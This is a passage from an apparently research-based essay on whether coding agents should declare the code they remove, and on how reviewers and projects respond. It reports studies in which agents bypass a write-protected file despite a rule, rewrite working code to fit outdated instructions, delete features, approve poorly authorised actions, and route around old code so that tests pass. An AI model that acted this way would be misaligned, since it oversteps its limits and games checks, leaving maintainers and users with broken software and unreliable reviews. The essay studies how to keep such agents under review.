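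These results are probably a best case. The researchers took the added rules from the benchmark's answer key, so the rules were complete, whereas a real user has to foresee what an agent might delete. The tasks involved cancelling jobs and deleting files or branches, not editing code. Some agents may also ignore a stated limit. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tested three models on tasks with a write-protected file. After a rules file prohibited bypassing the protection, two models stopped bypassing it, but Kimi K3 continued.

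Written instructions can also authorise a removal that nobody wants. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), researchers gave agents rules files that contradicted the existing code. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote working code to fit the file and removed a median of 198 lines. The original tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs when the researchers restored them. A check that only matched removals to instructions could have passed all of these rewrites. Adding one sentence that favoured the existing code stopped the rewrites, and the agents then reported the conflicts they found.

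Matching is therefore better for deciding who should look at a removal than for approving it. If the request names `export_xml`, a declaration is enough. If the request is vague or missing, as it will be for most contributions to public projects, the reviewer should treat the removal as unrequested and ask a person.

### The policies applied to the export module

In the export pull request, the description reads "Refactor export module, clean up". The tools have found the deleted function, the newly required `encoding` parameter and the deleted test, but not the new date format. They have also wrongly reported the moved helper as a deletion. The four policies would lead to different results:

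| Policy | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Block until the code is back | XML export, its test and the optional `encoding` return. The agent may also undo the harmless move. |
| Return the findings to the agent | The agent restores some items and justifies others. It may argue that nothing in the project calls `export_xml`, which doesn't rule out outside users. |
| Accept harmless removals and record the failure | The project records the omissions, but still has to decide about the function and the parameter, which aren't harmless. |
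| Judge only the code | A careful reviewer may find all four changes, including the date format. The word "refactor" stays in the project's history. |

None of these results suits every edit. Blocking is excessive for the helper, and only recording a failure is too little for a function that customers may use. Under the first three policies, the date format change also goes through unless the omissions prompt the reviewer to read further.

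### A graded response

A project could instead choose its response based on who is affected and how easily someone can undo the harm. The following scheme is an untested proposal.

| Who is affected, and can the harm be undone? | Response |
|---|---|
| Nobody, because the code only moved | Dismiss the finding. |
| Only maintainers, and the loss is easy to notice and repair | Accept the removal once the agent has declared it. |
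| Only maintainers at first, but the project has lost a safeguard | Return it to the agent, which restores the safeguard unless a maintainer accepts the loss. |
| Users or other programs, before release | Block the merge until a maintainer decides. If nobody does, restore the code or deprecate it first. |
| Users or other programs, after release | Revert first, then discuss, and correct the changelog. |

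For every real removal, the reviewer would also record the omission and read the rest of the diff more closely.

Version control can restore any deleted line, so the response should depend on whether the consequences can be reversed. Restoring `export_xml` before a release takes minutes and doesn't affect users. The new date format is more dangerous because, once it has been released, customers may have files in both formats, and reverting the code won't repair those files. It therefore deserves the stricter treatment even though it changes only one line.

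In the example, the maintainers would block the merge over the function, the parameter and, if the reviewer finds it, the date format, but the helper needs no action. If XML export stays removed, the agent only has to declare that it deleted the test, but if XML export is restored, the test must be restored too.

The agent shouldn't choose the grade itself. Even with the full rules, Codex's permission checker approved 16 of the 30 actions it had rated as poorly authorised and medium risk. For 15 of them, it cited the action being reversible, limited or small. A simple safeguard is to let the interface comparison set the minimum grade. Anything in the public interface would count as affecting users, even if the agent writes that nobody is affected or that it doesn't know.

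After a release, the project also has to decide how quickly to act. The Linux kernel guide calls for a fix within two or three days if the problem is severe or affects many users, and within about two weeks for other breaks that have reached a recent release. Node.js decides whether to revert a change based mainly on how it affects other software and how soon someone discovers the break. It has often reverted such changes in versions already in use and kept them in the main code for a future release. If `export_xml` had disappeared in 2.3.1, that would mean restoring it in 2.3.2 and removing it in 3.0.0 with a proper announcement.

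## Can a declaration rule backfire?

A declaration rule could backfire in three ways. Agents might keep obsolete code to avoid declaring its removal, or list so many trivial edits that reviewers stop reading. A tidy list might also make reviewers check the rest of the diff less carefully. Nobody seems to have tested a declaration rule for any of these effects. Researchers have measured similar behaviour in other settings, but applying their results to the rule is conjecture.

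### Keeping code that should go

Agents already tend to keep code that developers would delete. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* compared agents' code changes with the developers' own on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from Python projects. On 197 tasks that five models all solved, the models kept an average of 28.3% to 34.8% of the code that the developers had deleted. They edited the right file for more than 92% of these deletions but removed the exact line for at most 51.6%, so failing to find the file explains little of the gap.

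In 29.0% of passing patches (494 of 1,703), the models added a condition to route some inputs around the old code instead of deleting it. The researchers call this "Guard-and-Go". In its most common form, the guard handles the case in the bug report and the old code still runs for everything else.

A patch can differ from the developer's without being worse. To see how often the original tests overlooked a missing deletion, the researchers chose 34 tasks in which deletions made up at least a quarter of the developer's patch. They gave each task an extra check that fails if a particular piece of code the developer deleted is still present. Four newer models attempted every task. Of their 136 attempts, 63.2% passed the original tests, but only 41.9% also passed the new check. The check searches the source text without running it, so it would reject a working patch that kept the code. The drop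 therefore measures how often models keep code that developers removed, without showing how often keeping it does harm.

In these tasks, a model has to find the problem and write new code as well as delete old code. To test deletion alone, the researchers built CanItDelete, a benchmark of 200 tasks, each taken from a real commit in which a developer deleted lines from a file and added none. They chose large edits with at least three separate places to cut, and gave the model the whole file and a short request. A program, rather than another model, checked whether the model had deleted all the required code and kept everything else. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded on 79.0% of the tasks and the worst on 18.0%.

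Five models also tried the tasks with progressively more help. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| What the prompt contained | Correct | Required code left behind | All required code gone, but the edit was faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short request | 74.0% | 10.0% | 16.0% |
| Also an order to delete completely, without workarounds | 72.0% | 10.5% | 17.5% |
| Also the functions or regions involved | 74.0% | 9.5% | 16.5% |
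| Also the exact lines to delete | 80.5% | 3.0% | 16.5% |

When given the exact lines, the model rarely left in code it was required to remove, and most of its remaining failures were edits that deleted or changed too much. These faulty edits were about as common with the short request, except for Qwen3-235B, where they rose from 20.5% to 26.0% with the exact lines. Opus 4.8 had much less trouble and reached 97.7% on the 173 tasks it completed with every prompt.

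A declaration rule might make agents keep even more code. An agent that deletes `export_xml` has to fill in a five-field entry, while one that leaves an obsolete function in place can write "None". Existing evidence doesn't settle whether this would affect agents' choices. Telling the five models in the prompt to make complete deletions changed their success rates by at most 2.5 percentage points in either direction, so asking them to list deletions might have little effect too. But in Wynter's experiment, agents deleted far fewer features when a checker reported missing files and sent them back to work. A rule that only requires a list is more like the prompt instruction. If the server blocks every declared removal until someone approves it, the rule is more like Wynter's checker and more likely to discourage deletion, including deletion the project needs.

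The rule reduces this risk because it defines a removal as the loss of something the software could do, however many lines were deleted. Deleting unreachable code needs no entry, but hiding `export_xml` behind a setting that is always off does, because users lose XML export just as they would if the code were deleted. An agent that understands this gains nothing by hiding code instead of deleting it, so a project should put both examples in its rules file.

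### Why agents also delete too much

Agents may both miss necessary deletions and make unnecessary ones. *Towards Automatically Pruning Logging Code with Coding Agents* tested eight combinations of agent and model on 387 real changes in which developers had removed logging code. The agents received the source file and were told to remove some logging code, but not which code.

In 49.9% to 64.9% of the tasks, depending on the combination, agents removed logging code that the developers had kept. In 39.3% to 54.0% of the tasks, they kept logging code that the developers had removed. Nearly all the results were valid code, but only 11.1% to 19.6% removed exactly the same logging code as the developers and left unrelated code alone.

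Codex with GPT-5.6 Luna, the most cautious combination of agent and model in the study, also missed the most removals. It removed 291 pieces of logging code that the developers had kept and missed 514 that they had removed. OpenHands with DeepSeek V4 Flash removed 813 pieces that the developers had kept and missed 338 that they had removed. If a declaration rule made agents more cautious, it might likewise reduce unwanted deletions but increase missed ones, though the study didn't test any such rule.

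Many of these mismatches may be reasonable guesses. In one task, the developers removed a warning that appeared when a particular security component was missing, because its absence was normal on some systems. Claude Code kept that warning and removed messages about Android versions instead. It couldn't have known the developers' reason from the file. When the researchers supplied commit messages and developers' discussions, the share of matching results rose from 11.1% to 22.2% for one combination and from 19.6% to 28.2% for another, though some of the commit messages may have revealed the answer.

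It may seem odd that agents avoid deleting single lines in some studies and delete whole features to clear a defect in others. The likely explanation is that each task rewards a different shortcut:

| Task | What counts as finishing | An easy way to get there | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a reported bug | The tests pass | Add a condition around the old code | Keeps too much |
| Clear a rule violation | The violation is gone | Delete the feature that contains it | Deletes too much |
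| Follow an outdated rules file | The code matches the file | Rewrite working code | Deletes too much |
| Remove unspecified logging code | Some logging code is gone | Guess which | Both |

Agents also tend to change code when they should leave it alone. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents 200 bug reports about problems that developers had already fixed. The agents made undesirable code changes in 35% to 65% of cases, and they needed to be told explicitly that leaving the code alone could be a success. This tendency also varies between agents. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Codex CLI rewrote working code in 12 of 40 projects, while Claude Code never did so with the same files.

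These studies don't show that agents' patches are generally bloated. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined 7,660 successful patches from 18 models. They undid each block of changed code in turn and reran the tests to see whether it was necessary. On SWE-bench Verified, about 11% of the blocks in an average agent patch were unnecessary, compared with about 14% for developers. A stricter check that also compared behaviour reversed the order, so neither group is clearly better. The method also can't detect Guard-and-Go, because a guard counts as necessary if a test fails without it, even if the agent could have deleted the old code instead.

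### Declaring too much

An agent can make its declaration complete by listing everything it touched. If every entry is true, the declaration scores 100% on both completeness and accuracy, even when the only removal that matters is fifteenth on the list. Scoring agents on those two measures alone gives them no reason to leave out trivia.

Nobody seems to have measured over-declaration by coding agents, but programmers have long had a similar problem with static analysis tools, which look for possible defects without running the code. *A Critical Comparison on Six Static Analysis Tools* (2021) found that between 18% and 57% of the tools' warnings were correct. *How to Find Actionable Static Analysis Warnings* (2022) describes the many false alarms as a barrier to adoption, and it counts warnings that developers choose not to act on as false alarms. Trivial declarations resemble those warnings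 because they are true but useless. According to *Deploying Static Analysis* (2022), a practical guide, true but useless warnings usually outnumber incorrect ones.

Someone who knows the code can dismiss a useless warning quickly, but anyone else can take longer, and the person reading a declaration often didn't write or request the change. The irritation may do more harm than the lost time. *Static Analysis Deployment Pitfalls* (2022) warns that rejecting false alarms takes little time but provokes "a disproportionate amount of developer resistance". Both guides still describe static analysis tools as well worth using, because the tools find bugs much more efficiently than other methods.

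Something similar happens in code review. A developer in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) recalled that the first versions of a review bot were "super noisy and so people are going to ignore it". In the same study's survey, 45% of developers frequently saw AI-generated comments that the change's author hadn't answered. Some of those comments may not have needed a response, but 23% of developers at least sometimes saw unanswered comments that they thought needed one.

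A few trivial entries can swamp the useful ones because most pull requests remove nothing important. Suppose that one pull request in ten contains a removal the reviewer needs to know about, and that the agent always lists it. If *r* is the average number of useful entries per pull request and *t* the average number of trivial ones, then:

*useful share* = *r* / (*r* + *t*)

Here *r* is 0.1. If each entry takes 20 seconds to read, 100 pull requests give these results:

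| Trivial entries per pull request | Total entries | Useful share | Reading time per useful entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% | 20 seconds |
| 0.5 | 60 | 17% | 2 minutes |
| 1 | 110 | 9% | 3 minutes 40 seconds |
| 2 | 210 | 5% | 7 minutes |
| 5 | 510 | 2% | 17 minutes |

One trivial entry in every second pull request is enough to bring the useful share below that of the least precise static analysis tool.

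The entry format offers some protection, because the agent must use the "What" field to state what no longer works. An agent that has deleted a blank line or renamed a local variable has nothing to put there and should write "None". Short entries also help. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that developers more often acted on AI review comments that were concise and contained code. A project could also ask reviewers to mark useless entries now and then, since checks for completeness and accuracy don't measure whether entries are useful.

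Over-declaration may be less common than omission. When Goel and colleagues asked agents to find the unnecessary code in their own patches, the agents found only 35.5% of it, and 65.7% of what they flagged was unnecessary. They therefore flagged only about half as many blocks as were unnecessary. Recognising unnecessary code is a different task from recognising a removal, though, and a rule that punishes omissions could lead agents to over-declare.

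### Trusting the declaration too much

Reviewers who have a list of things to check may stop looking for anything else. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 29 developers, who wrote 72 reviews of small programs containing planted defects. The developers either started from scratch, received a review written by ChatGPT, or received a review that identified every planted defect.

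ChatGPT's reviews mentioned 42% of the planted defects on average. Developers who started from these reviews reported a median of 50%, the same as those who worked alone, so they added very little of their own. They concentrated on the places the reviews pointed out, commenting on 371 different lines of code in total, compared with 484 for the developers without help. They also didn't save any time.

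Developers given the prepared review didn't find fewer defects overall, but they seem to have relied on ChatGPT's findings in place of some of their own searching. This could do more harm with a declaration, because the changes a reviewer most needs to look for are the ones the agent left out. A reviewer who reads that `export_xml` is gone and `encoding` is now required might check both and miss an undeclared change to the date format.

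*Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) found no such narrowing. In the study, 85 developers reviewed a code change, and some of them saw an existing comment about one bug. Those developers were no less likely to find a bug of a different type. When the comment concerned a type of bug that reviewers don't usually look for, it worked as a reminder, and developers who saw it were more likely to find another bug of that type.

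Reviewers in one experiment saw a single comment, while those in the other saw ChatGPT's full review, which might look complete in a way that a single comment doesn't. A declaration is more like the full review, especially if it says "None". But the reminder effect could also apply, since an entry about one deleted validation check might lead a reviewer to look for others.

#### Reasons and labels

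The "Why" field could also make a bad removal more persuasive. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, showed 34 participants real pull requests with an AI recommendation to accept or reject each one. Participants agreed with 66.67% of the recommendations when they saw only the verdict and 89.22% when they also saw reasons. When explanations of specific lines of code were added, agreement was 77.45%. This might mean the detailed explanations gave people more to question, but only the increase from 66.67% to 89.22% was statistically significant. The AI's verdict always matched the project's real decision, so the experiment can't show whether reasons make people accept mistakes.

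Explanatory text can influence programmers in other settings too. Li, Treude and Turel (2025) found in an experiment with 173 programmers that comments in AI-generated code affected how much of it people adopted, whatever their expertise (*Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*).

Labels may have a more helpful effect. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code, but didn't scan it more thoroughly. This suggests that marking a removal would draw attention to it. The study didn't measure whether participants found more defects.

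Practitioners seem aware of the danger. In the *Level Up!* survey, 46% of respondents often worried that overreliance on AI would make reviews shallower. The 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* said their own independent reasoning mattered more than tests or explanations before approving an AI-written change. But these are opinions, and people may review differently when busy.

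#### When a declaration passes for permission

A reviewer might also assume that a removal is acceptable because the agent announced it. No experiment seems to have tested this. The "Requested by" field should reduce the risk, as should having a named person approve each unrequested removal separately.

Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers inspect the code themselves before they see an automated review, so that they still search independently. Delaying every declaration in this way would defeat much of its purpose, which is to tell reviewers where to look. A project could delay declarations only for risky changes, such as those that touch validation or security, and show them immediately for routine changes.

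### An experiment to measure the net effect

An experiment would need to test agents and reviewers separately, because the rule could change both what agents delete and what reviewers notice.

In the first part, agents would do the same tasks with and without the rule. A third group would receive a general request to summarise their changes, which would show whether any effect came from the rule itself or from having to write a report. The tasks should include cases where deletion is right, where it is wrong and where no change is necessary:

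| Kind of task | Existing model for it | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| The agent should delete something | The 34 tasks with added deletion checks | Needed deletions made |
| Deletion is tempting but wrong | Wynter's pull requests with planted violations | Unwanted deletions made |
| The code needs no change | The 200 bug reports about problems already fixed | Trivial and false entries |

The number of runs depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. Suppose agents make 70% of needed deletions without the rule, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 60%. With the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about:

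*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353 runs

Running each of the 34 deletion tasks eleven times would give 374 runs. However, repeated runs of the same task tend to be similar, so it would be better to use more tasks and run each one fewer times.

In the second part, developers would review the resulting pull requests, with the declaration visible to a randomly chosen half. Some declarations should be complete, some should omit a removal and some should include trivial entries. The researchers would record how long each review took, which undeclared removals the reviewer found and whether the reviewer approved the change. They should conceal the purpose of the experiment, as Spadini and colleagues did, since reviewers who know it concerns missing removals will look for them. They should also measure review times carefully, since Tufano and colleagues had to exclude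 13 of their 72 reviews from the time analysis for clearly wrong measurements.

The researchers could then combine the results into a net benefit *B*, in hours per 100 pull requests:

*B* = *UL* − *DK* − *T*

*U* is the number of unwanted removals the rule keeps out of merged code, and *L* is the harm each would have caused. *D* is the number of needed deletions that agents no longer make, *K* is the harm from each missed deletion, and *T* is the extra review time.

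Suppose the rule prevents two unwanted removals that would each have wasted ten hours, but also prevents five needed deletions that would each have saved one hour. If declarations add three minutes to each of 100 reviews, or five hours in total, the project saves 20 − 5 − 5 = 10 hours. If trivial entries raise the added time to ten minutes per review, the project loses nearly two hours. With these numbers, the rule saves time only if it adds less than nine minutes per review.
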